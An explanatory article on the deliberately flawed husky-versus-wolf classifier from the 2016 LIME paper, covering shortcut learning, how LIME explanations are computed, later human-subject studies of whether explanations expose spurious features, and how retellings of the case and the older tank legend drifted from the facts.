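# Husky or wolf: the image classifier that looked at the snow

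## What was the snow classifier, and why was it built to fail?

The husky-or-wolf classifier is a small image-recognition program that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, then at the University of Washington, deliberately trained badly for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Its task was to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and they chose training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The trained program predicted "Wolf" for any picture with snow or a light background at the bottom, and "Husky" for the rest, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers needed a program with a known fault to test whether people, in this case 27 graduate students, would spot the fault once they saw explanations of the program's predictions.

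A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photo, to one of several labelled classes. Its makers collect correctly labelled examples, called training data, instead of writing the rule by hand. A fitting procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers agree with the labels. Snow in these photographs is a spurious feature, a property of the input that occurs with the correct label in the training data but has no dependable link to it elsewhere, since wolves also live in dry forests and people walk huskies in the snow. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut, and it works only while the feature and the label occur together.

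### What a test score leaves out

Developers normally check a classifier by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of labelled examples kept out of training that it gets right. Ribeiro and colleagues argued against trusting a model on this figure alone. The held-out examples come from the same collection as the training examples, so they share its accidental patterns. If every wolf in the collection was photographed on snow, every wolf in the held-out set will be on snow too, and a classifier that has learned only to detect snow will label all of them correctly. The shortcut fails under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, for instance when somebody runs the classifier on photographs from a zoo in July.

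The paper cites a medical example from earlier work, in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict, in both the training and validation data. A model could score well by relying on the ID and still be useless for new patients. This problem is hard to spot from the raw data and predictions, but it is obvious when "patient ID" appears near the top of a list of reasons for a prediction.

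The authors also created the problem deliberately with product reviews. They added ten meaningless features, each of which appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other during training and validation, but equally often in both classes in the final test. They then trained pairs of classifiers until they found a pair whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%, so choosing between the two by validation accuracy would have been no better than chance.

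Held-out accuracy is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and the two can diverge. In *LIME*, a blog post of April 2016, Ribeiro objected only to making it the sole ground for trust, since the way people gather data can introduce correlations that the real world lacks. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) declined to pick their best model by validation accuracy, because validation data from the same pool as the training data may carry the same spurious correlations.

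People can make up for what the score leaves out because they know things about wolves and patients that are not in the dataset. To use that knowledge, they have to see what a prediction is based on. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a tool for showing them this, and the snow classifier was one of the cases used to test it.

### Twenty photographs

The authors chose 20 training photographs by hand. They ran each one through the opening layers of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained to recognise objects, and took the output of its first max-pooling layer, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. They then fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in common use, to those numbers rather than to the pixels. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the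 total into a probability between 0 and 1.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), the Inception paper cited in the LIME paper, gives the output of that layer as a grid of 56 by 56 positions with 64 numbers at each. That makes 200,704 numbers per photograph, and as many weights to set from 20 examples. With so many weights, a perfect fit exists for practically any labelling of 20 photographs, even a random one.

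After training, the researchers ran the classifier on 60 more images. They reported that it predicted "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "Husky" otherwise. They do not report its accuracy on these images or say how many of the animals were wolves. An accuracy figure would not have meant much, because it would have depended almost entirely on how many of the huskies were on snow.

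The 20 training photographs could not have taught the classifier to distinguish wolves from snow. The rules "answer Wolf if the animal is a wolf" and "answer Wolf if there is snow" both give the right answer for every photograph. A husky on snow or a wolf on grass would have distinguished the two rules, but both were left out of the training set. Even 20,000 photographs of the same kind would not have helped, because the rules would still agree on every one.

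So the labels do not explain why training produced the snow rule in particular, and the paper gives no reason. A plausible reason, though this is inference, is that snow was much easier to extract from the numbers the classifier received. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) reports that the first layer of nearly every image network learns to detect colour blobs and edges at particular angles. Based on the layer sizes in the Inception paper, each of the 200,704 numbers depends on a square of just 11 by 11 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, which is too small to hold a recognisable muzzle. Logistic regression can only take a weighted sum of these numbers, so to pick out a wolf it would have to combine edges whose places change with every pose. Brightness along the bottom of the picture, by contrast, is already a sum of local readings. Inception's last layers, which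 had to separate Siberian huskies from Eskimo dogs, might have made the animal easier to find, though that is also a guess.

Work on simpler cases supports the idea that a model can rely on a feature because it is easy to learn. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a linear classifier a stable feature that always matched the label, a shortcut feature that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and a lot of random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier got all of them right. On test data where the shortcut usually pointed the wrong way, it scored under 40%, worse than guessing, even though the stable feature was still available. They attribute this to ordinary training, which moves such a model towards the smallest weights that still put every training example clearly on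 the correct side of the boundary. A large feature needs only a small weight to do this.

In the husky and wolf training photographs, snow matched the label every time, so a simplified version can be worked out by hand. It has no noise and two features, snow with size 10 and the animal with size 1, each positive for wolf and negative for husky. Their weights are *u* and *v*. Each training example requires 10*u* + *v* to be at least 1, and the smallest weights that satisfy this (the lowest *u*² + *v*²) are *u* = 10/101 and *v* = 1/101. Snow then supplies 100/101 of the score. A husky on snow scores 100/101 − 1/101 = 99/101, which is well on the wolf side. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and nobody measured it for the real photographs.

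Small weights are probably only part of the explanation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) showed that linear networks learn a feature sooner when it dominates the training data, and that the feature keeps more influence after training, even under a method that discourages large margins. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that in deep, nonlinear models, how available a feature is can outweigh how well it predicts. The snow classifier's trainable part was linear, so the second result applies only by analogy. But snow and wolf predicted the training labels equally well, so availability needed only to break a tie.

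*Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Utrecht University, is the nearest thing to a direct check. It rebuilt the experiment with new pictures, since the originals were not available, using ten wolves with snow in the lower half and ten huskies without. It fitted the logistic regression to raw colour values instead of using Inception. The explanations still picked out white areas low in the frame, which suggests that colour alone is enough to produce a classifier that tends to rely on snow. The new classifier was rougher than the original, though. It got seven out of ten test photographs with the same built-in bias right, and one of its errors was a wolf with only a little snow at the bottom of the picture.

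### How LIME explains one answer

LIME alters the photograph, runs the classifier on the altered copies, and works out from the scores which parts of the picture mattered. It is called "model-agnostic" because it works on any classifier, without needing access to the inside. "Local" means that the explanation should match the classifier's behaviour around this one photograph, and may be wrong about others. LIME is a feature attribution method, meaning that it scores the parts of an input by how much they contributed to a prediction.

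For a photograph the procedure runs as follows.

1. LIME cuts the picture into super-pixels, connected patches of similar pixels. A row of ones and zeros can now describe any altered copy, with 1 for a patch on show and 0 for a patch under grey.
2. It makes a large number of copies, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for the class in question, here "Wolf".
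4. It gives each copy a weight according to how close the copy is to the original, so that a picture with two grey patches counts for more than one that is nearly all grey.
5. It fits a simple linear model, which predicts the score by adding up one number per visible patch, and allows only a few of those numbers to differ from zero. The patches with the largest positive numbers are the explanation.

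In an introduction for O'Reilly, the authors run these steps on a photograph of a tree frog. The patches that support the answer "tree frog" mostly cover the animal's face. The second guess from Google's network was "pool table", and the explanation for that class highlights the frog's hands and eyes, which look rather like billiard balls on green cloth.

The paper states the method in two equations. Write *x* for the photograph, *f* for the classifier, *g* for a candidate simple model and *G* for the set of all such candidates. Each altered copy has two forms, the picture *z* and the row of ones and zeros *z*′. The explanation ξ(*x*) is then

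ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ L(*f*, *g*, Πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]  (1)

In words: of all the simple models, take the one with the smallest total of unfaithfulness, L, and complexity, Ω. For linear models Ω is a plain cut-off. It is zero if the model uses at most *K* patches and infinite if it uses more. Unfaithfulness is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the sampled copies:

L(*f*, *g*, Πₓ) = Σ Πₓ(*z*) · ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′) )²  (2)

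For each copy, the method squares the gap between the classifier's score and the simple model's prediction, then multiplies it by the closeness weight Πₓ(*z*) = exp(−D(*x*, *z*)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finding the best *K* patches exactly would take too long, so the method approximates them. It selects patches with Lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then sets their weights with ordinary least squares. In 2016, explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

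### Three patches, worked through

As an invented example, suppose LIME has cut a photograph of a husky on snow into three patches: snow (*s*), head (*h*) and body (*b*). Each variable is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the classifier's wolf score is 0.14 + 0.70*s* + 0.04*h* + 0.02*b*. LIME has access only to the scores of the eight possible copies of the photograph, not to this formula.

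| Snow | Head | Body | Wolf score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

Any two rows that differ only in the snow, such as those scoring 0.90 and 0.20, differ by 0.70. Covering the head lowers the score by 0.04, covering the body lowers it by 0.02, and the all-grey picture scores 0.14. A linear model with those four numbers reproduces the whole table, so every squared error in equation (2) is zero, whatever the closeness weights. No other four numbers do this, so the fit recovers the classifier's own weights, and the explanation highlights the snow. With *K* = 1 and all copies counting equally, LIME would keep only the snow and return 0.17 + 0.70*s*.

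The simple model in the 2016 paper has no constant term. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives a fuller account and includes one in the fit. Without the constant, least squares on these eight scores gives weights of 0.77 for snow, 0.11 for the head and 0.09 for the body, which keeps the weights in the right order but gets their sizes wrong.

A real photograph yields around 60 patches, far too many for LIME to try every combination, so it tries a sample (1,000 copies by default in the software that Garreau and Mardaoui studied). Real scores also don't usually lie on a straight line, and when they don't, the fit is only an approximation near the original picture.

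The fill colour also affects LIME's results. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for a classifier linear in the pixels, the LIME weight of a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of the classifier's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and the fill. If the fill resembles the patch, the weight is close to zero. The software's default fill is the patch's own average colour, which would barely change smooth white snow, so LIME could give snow little weight even if the classifier relied on it. Grey does remove the snow's brightness. When van Busschbach replaced grey with black, the top-ranked patches changed but still tended to be snow.

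The same thesis reports a stranger result for a husky on bare ground, where every patch got a weight of zero. The classifier had answered "Husky" because there was no white at the bottom of the picture, and greying out patches never adds white. Bender and colleagues count this among the general weaknesses of feature attribution, which cannot highlight something that is absent.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a limit of their explanation method. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, the tint covers the whole picture, so no list of visible and hidden patches can express that reason. Snow is easier to handle because it lies in one part of the frame and a grey patch can cover it.

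## Do explanations help people notice that a model relies on the wrong thing?

LIME can mark the snow in a photograph, but a person still has to infer from the marked patches that the classifier is unsound. The 2016 experiment tested that step on 27 people. After they saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Later studies with separate comparison groups support part of this result. Explanations can help people work out what rule a classifier follows, at least when the cue is as obvious as snow. They are much less reliable at getting people to reject a faulty model if nobody has told them what fault to look for.

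### Ten photographs and 27 people

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted subjects who already knew about spurious correlations. The first version of their paper describes the subjects as graduate students and professors in machine learning and its applications, and the final version as graduate students who had taken a machine learning course.

Each subject first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked whether the subject trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how the subject thought it told wolves from huskies. They then showed the same ten photographs with explanations and repeated the questions. Three evaluators independently judged whether each subject's answers mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent, and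 the researchers used the majority judgment.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At the start, 17 people distrusted the classifier but only 12 had named the snow, so at least five distrusted it without naming the snow, perhaps just because it got two pictures out of ten wrong. At the end, three people trusted it and only two had not named the snow, so at least one person named the snow as a possible cue and still trusted the classifier.

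### How strong is the 2016 result?

The experiment had no control group. The same people saw the same photographs twice, so some may have spotted the snow because they had a second look. Others may have taken the repeated questions as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A group that saw the ten photographs twice without explanations would have shown how much of the change came from seeing them and being questioned again.

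People could also identify the cue from the ten photographs without seeing the explanations, and 12 did. The classifier's output matched the animal in eight photographs and the snow in all ten. Without the two mistakes, snow would have appeared with every wolf and no husky, and only the explanations could have shown whether the classifier was using the animal or the snow. That test would have been harder and probably more realistic, since a developer who doesn't suspect the snow has no reason to look for a photograph of a husky in it.

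Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, and they report no significance test. The usual test for before-and-after answers is McNemar's, which uses only the people who changed their answers. If the second viewing had no systematic effect, those people would be equally likely to change in either direction. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

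The paper gives only totals, so we can't tell how many people changed their minds in each direction. The number who trusted the model fell by seven, which allows four cases, ranging from seven people losing trust and nobody gaining it to ten losing it and three gaining it. In the first case, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 0.016.

| Gained trust | Lost trust | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
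| 0 | 7 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.092 |

The fall in trust is significant at the 0.05 level only if no more than one person moved towards trust. That seems likely enough, since the explanations gave little reason to trust the classifier more, but the published figures don't show how many people did. The evidence is much stronger for the increase in people naming snow. At most two people can have stopped naming it, and even then p is only 0.0023. Chance is a poor explanation for that change, but the test can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of looking a second time.

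The same paper describes a larger experiment on text, with people who weren't machine learning experts. Two classifiers had learned to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts, and one of them relied on details such as message headers and authors' names. That classifier was more accurate than the other on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. The researchers ran each version of the test with 100 people, and the workers were good at picking the better classifier with every kind of explanation.

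This experiment also had no group without explanations. Its task was easier than the husky test because subjects could compare two classifiers instead of judging only one, and a list of header words looks odd next to a list of religious ones. The closest thing to a comparison is an earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, in which participants looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still did not notice the data's serious problems.

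### Predicting the classifier's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used huskies and wolves again, with a design that fills most of these gaps. Its results come from 242 Mechanical Turk workers, each in only one of eight groups. One group saw no explanations. Another saw a sham explanation, a map of whatever tends to catch the eye in a photograph, drawn by a program without reference to the classifier. The sham controlled for the possibility that any coloured map makes people pay more attention, which the 2016 test had left open. The other six groups each saw explanations from a different feature attribution method. LIME was not among them, and the most similar method was Occlusion, which covers one small square of the picture at a time and records how the score changes.

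The researchers asked participants to predict the classifier's answers rather than say whether they trusted it. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, depending on their group, explanations. They then predicted its answers on seven new photographs, without explanations. The classifier was a version of Inception that relied on the background. It was wrong on about half the pictures, so a participant who simply named the animal would score around 50%.

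| Group | Round 1 (% correct) | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Sham explanation | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Saliency | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 |

Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, did best. Its group averaged 82% over the three rounds, against 62% for the group without explanations. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also beat the group without explanations by a statistically significant margin, but the other three methods did not. The sham group did slightly worse than the group without explanations. Since no participant saw both conditions, the differences can't come from people looking at the problem a second time.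 This is stronger evidence that pointing at the background helps people than the 2016 experiment provided, although it doesn't test LIME itself. The instructions also told participants that the AI made mistakes and asked them to work out its behaviour, so they were suspicious from the start, which a busy developer might not be.

The choice of method mattered a good deal. Saliency marks the pixels where a tiny change would alter the score most. When a classifier uses a broad area such as snow, this produces a scatter of dots, and Saliency helped little with the huskies. On a second task, telling apart two families of leaves, it worked better than the other methods. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the leaf classifier used fine details such as veins and leaf edges. People shown Grad-CAM or Occlusion maps, which are too coarse to show veins, did not do significantly better on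 the leaves than people shown no explanations.

On a third task, none of the six methods beat having no explanation. The classifier had to tell kit foxes from red foxes in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, and the researchers again chose pictures so that half its answers were wrong. The Grad-CAM group scored between 52% and 55% in each round, slightly below the group that saw no maps.

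Colin and colleagues explain this failure by distinguishing "where" from "what". A heat map shows where in the picture the evidence is, but not what about that region matters. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responded to the ear's shape, size or colour. With the husky, knowing "where" is almost enough, because a highlight on the snow leaves little else to work out.

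To test the idea, the researchers used a program that estimates how alike two images look to people, and compared the highlighted regions of the two classes in each task. The similarity was between 0.24 and 0.31 for huskies and wolves, depending on the method, and between 0.38 and 0.41 for the foxes. This fits the idea, but there were only three tasks, and one result fits less well. On the leaves, the regions highlighted by Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any value for the foxes, yet the method still helped people significantly. Heat maps may become less useful as similarity rises, with no fixed point at which they stop working.

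They also checked whether automatic quality scores could replace tests on people. One common score measures how far the classifier's confidence drops when the pixels that an explanation ranks highest are deleted. This score was a poor guide to which methods helped people. An explanation can reflect the classifier accurately without helping the viewer understand it.

### Do people reject the faulty model?

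Someone who understands a classifier's rule may still approve the classifier, as at least one subject did in 2016. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) therefore asked 54 people to judge whether classifiers were ready for customers. The participants, most of whom had some experience of machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. One of the models was trained on photographs in which each of ten breeds had its own background. For example, every Great Pyrenees was on snow, and every Chihuahua was against a blue sky. Participants saw photographs, the model's answers and heat maps, then rated the model's readiness from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

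With plain gradient maps (which Colin and colleagues call Saliency) and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for the one trained on the backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, the median was 3 for both, and the mean was higher for the bad model, at 3.05 against 2.81. For every method, most participants said that the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some of them still recommended the model.

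Other kinds of faulty model fared worse. One trained on wrong labels got medians of 1, 2 and 1. Participants rejected it mainly because its answers were visibly wrong, and paid little attention to the maps. The researchers tested the background model on photographs with the same planted backgrounds, so its answers probably looked fine and the maps were the only sign of the problem. In a separate check with birds on sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, they confirmed that 15 attribution methods, including LIME, put weight on the background. The maps contained evidence of the problem, but participants did not reliably reject the model because of it. Every group had maps, so it is unknown how many people would have rejected the model without them.

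Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added that missing group. About half of their 200 participants had trained a model before. The researchers told some participants that the dog-breed model might rely on spurious signals and gave the others no warning. Besides SmoothGrad and a condition with predictions only, they tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training pictures by how much they affected an answer. The ratings again ran from 1 to 5, and these are the medians.

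| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who were not warned, those who saw only predictions rated the spurious model 4, and those who saw any of the explanations rated it 3. The difference is statistically significant, so the explanations had an effect. But 3 is the middle of the scale, neither approval nor rejection, so the researchers still concluded that participants had not rejected the model. Only warned participants who saw TCAV explanations rated it below 3.

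For influence functions, even the drop may not show that people detected the problem. They also gave the sound model a 3, which seems more like general caution than an ability to tell the two models apart. SmoothGrad and TCAV did better, with a 4 for the sound model and a 3 for the spurious one. The word "ineffective" in the paper's title therefore reflects a strict standard, though a sensible one for the paper's intended case, in which an engineer must decide whether a hospital should use an X-ray model that relies on a hospital tag without the engineer's knowledge. Medians on a five-point scale are also crude. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the spurious model above the sound one, an odd result that is a reason not to rely on any single cell in the table.

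Part of the problem is that, according to Adebayo and colleagues, a user can confirm the fault with a heat map only by choosing a picture that contains the spurious signal and asking for the explanation of the class that goes with it. The 2016 subjects saw a husky on snow with the reasons for "Wolf", which met both conditions. Someone who has never thought of snow might inspect only huskies on grass, and van Busschbach found that LIME can give every patch of such a picture a weight of zero.

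How well heat maps work also depends on the type of signal. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely heat maps matched the correct explanation, with 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for a visible tag, depending on the method and dataset, and from 0.13 to 0.35 for a blurred background. Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not depend on it, so a user who knew what to look for could wrongly conclude that a model relied on the tag.

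### Evidence that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They tested whether explanations contain evidence of an unknown spurious signal, regardless of whether a person can see it, by using a separate classifier in place of the person. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the separate classifier on explanations from 140 of these models, then used it to predict, from one explanation at a time, whether each of the remaining 60 relied on the signal. Guessing would be right half the time.

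Using heat maps, it answered correctly in 72% to 83% of cases for simple drawings of shapes and 99% to 100% for pictures of three-dimensional shapes. Accuracy on the three-dimensional shapes stayed at 98% or more even when the pictures did not contain the signal and belonged to classes unconnected with it. The authors saw nothing in those heat maps that would alert a person. They conclude that the information is often there but imperceptible to human users, though its imperceptibility is their own judgement because the study had no human participants.

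The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest, because Adebayo and colleagues measured what people did with explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues measured what a program could extract from them. Unlike any human tester, the program had also been trained on explanations from 70 models with the very fault in question, all correctly labelled, so the signal was "unknown" only in the sense that nobody had described it. An engineer with a single model and a new kind of fault has no such collection. The method might still suit an organisation that trains many similar models and can plant faults in some of them, though results on geometric shapes are weak evidence of how well it would work on photographs or X-rays.

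### Reviewing concepts instead of heat maps

Another approach is to have people inspect the concepts a model uses. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses models that score a picture for a set of concepts, then choose the label from those scores alone. Each concept comes with a short description or some example image patches, and a person marks it to keep or remove. A bird expert, for example, might remove "beach" and "grass". This avoids two of the difficulties above. The user doesn't have to guess the spurious signal in advance, provided that the model has a recognisable concept for it, and doesn't have to find a picture that exposes it.

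Enouen and Galhotra retrain the model instead of only deleting the rejected concepts, because the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, or the model may have relied on the rejected ones so heavily that it performs badly without them. They score every training picture for the rejected concepts and make a second copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between concept and label. A small classifier then estimates the probability η that a pair of label and concept scores came from the shuffled copy, and the picture gets the weight η/(1 − η). Pictures typical of the original data, such as a waterbird on a beach, get a low weight, and unusual ones, such as a waterbird on grass, get a high weight. The method also alters some of the typical pictures, for example by adding an image of bamboo to a waterbird on water.

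With feedback from people and from a language model, the procedure raised accuracy on the group of pictures classified least accurately by up to 26% over the original model. That figure reflects the marking and the retraining together, so it does not measure how well people spot a bad concept. Reweighting also needs exceptions, such as a wolf on grass, to give more weight to. The 20 husky and wolf photographs included none, so if a person had struck out "snow", any improvement would have had to come from altering the pictures.

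## Was it an accident, and do such accidents happen?

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they had trained the snow classifier badly on purpose, though many later accounts leave that out. Researchers have found similar accidental cases in models that work with text, photographs and X-rays, but nobody has a reliable count of how common they are. Recent models still make such errors. In a 2025 test, models that answer questions about pictures scored 30 to 50 percentage points lower on pictures generated to contain a misleading cue than on ordinary questions. However, such cues seem to explain only a small share of everyday mistakes.

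### How the story changed

The University of California, Irvine, published a report of a talk Singh gave one July to a meeting of the Association for Computing Machinery. According to the report, one of his students built the classifier in a few hours, and it "seemed to work—at first". The report does not mention that the researchers picked the photographs to produce the fault. Singh may have told the story as a puzzle for the audience, or the writer may have left out the detail.

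In a June 2017 article about how machines should learn, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described a neural network that told dogs from wolves by looking for grass and snow. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, compared this with the LIME paper and concluded that Nikolaychuk had misremembered the paper. The grass is also an addition, since the paper specifies only that the huskies had no snow behind them.

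Research papers made larger changes to the story. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite the LIME paper as showing that "current deep neural networks" separate wolves from huskies mainly by snow. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, attribute the rule to "the trained network". *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) says the network had "reasonable accuracy" and presents the case as a typical example of undesired bias, just after warning that developers may not notice such behaviour until an application is in use.

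None of this fits the experiment well. The researchers trained only a logistic regression on top of Inception's early layers, so we can infer little from the result about what a whole deep network would learn from the same photographs. They also didn't report an accuracy figure.

Retellings mislead most when they leave out that Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier flawed on purpose, as a test. An engineer who sprays canned smoke at a smoke detector learns whether the detector works, but not how often buildings catch fire. When the story is told as an accident, the classifier seems to be evidence of how often models fail and how easily their makers miss it. Ribeiro and colleagues did think that accidents in data collection often cause this problem, and they introduced the experiment as an effort to reproduce it, but reproducing a problem on purpose can't show how often it happens by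 accident.

A bare citation can have a similar effect. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many models base their predictions on context, and cite the LIME paper as one of seven sources. They do not mention huskies there, so a reader can't tell that the model behind this citation, presumably the snow classifier, was deliberately built to fail.

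### The tank story

An older story changed in a similar way. In a version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks among trees. It did well, even on pictures kept out of training, then failed completely on a new batch. Somebody eventually noticed that the photographer had taken the pictures with tanks on a sunny day and the ones without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell sunny weather from cloudy.

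Branwen collected many versions of this story and found no original source for any of them. They also contradict each other. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine, and in others under cloud. In the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the cause was two rolls of film that had been developed differently. The versions also differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood.

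The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen found no sign that anyone confirmed this, and thinks the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Their method converted pictures to outlines, which discards overall brightness, so it probably could not have failed in the way Fredkin suggested. The Army then classified the project's final reports, which would have made a public rebuttal difficult.

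Parts of this reconstruction are guesswork, because Fredkin did not name the speaker and the email describes a fifty-year-old memory. Still, if someone in the audience raised an objection and people later retold it as a finding, that would explain both the missing source and the contradictory details. The husky story is easier to correct, because the experiment did take place and anyone can look up the sentence in which the researchers state their intent.

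### Failures nobody planned

The LIME paper's newsgroup classifier is a better example of an accident than its husky classifier. It learned to distinguish atheist from Christian posts using a public collection that Ribeiro and colleagues had not tampered with. The word "Posting", part of the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. If the two classes were equally large, a rule that classified posts with this word as atheist and all others as Christian would be right about 72% of the time, without using any words about religion. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

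The classifier labeled 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly, but only 57.3% of the new web pages. Half of those pages were atheist and half Christian, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Removing many of the unreliable features by hand lowered accuracy on the held-out posts by 5.4 points and raised it on the web pages by 11.7. The cleaned classifier still did nearly 20 points worse on the web pages than on the posts, so the removed features do not explain the whole drop. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in other ways, and the cleaning may have missed some unreliable features.

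*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports a case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that research teams used to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a lower corner. One classifier, of a type common before neural networks became standard, relied mainly on that tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the "horse" answer, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". According to Samek and Müller, the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had overlooked the tag for years.

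Removing the tag barely changed the output of a neural network trained on the same pictures, because it used the horse and rider. But the software padded the edges of each picture to make it square, and the network learned to use plain blue padding as a cue for "aeroplane". The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps by eye, and found it only with a program that sorts large numbers of them into clusters.

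The best-known medical case, described by Geirhos and colleagues, is a classifier that detected pneumonia well on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. To see why this works, suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 80% of patients at one and 20% at the other have pneumonia. A program that reads only the token can be right 80% of the time, even though it gives every patient at a hospital the same answer. This method fails at a third hospital, because the program hasn't learned how common pneumonia is there.

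Branwen lists several more such accidents. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the classifier sorted the photographs by the bubbles instead of the insects. Other examples are less clear. A skin cancer program gave higher risk scores to moles that doctors had marked with purple ink, but if doctors tend to mark the worrying ones, the ink is real evidence of risk. Whether it counts as a spurious feature depends on whether doctors elsewhere use the ink in the same way.

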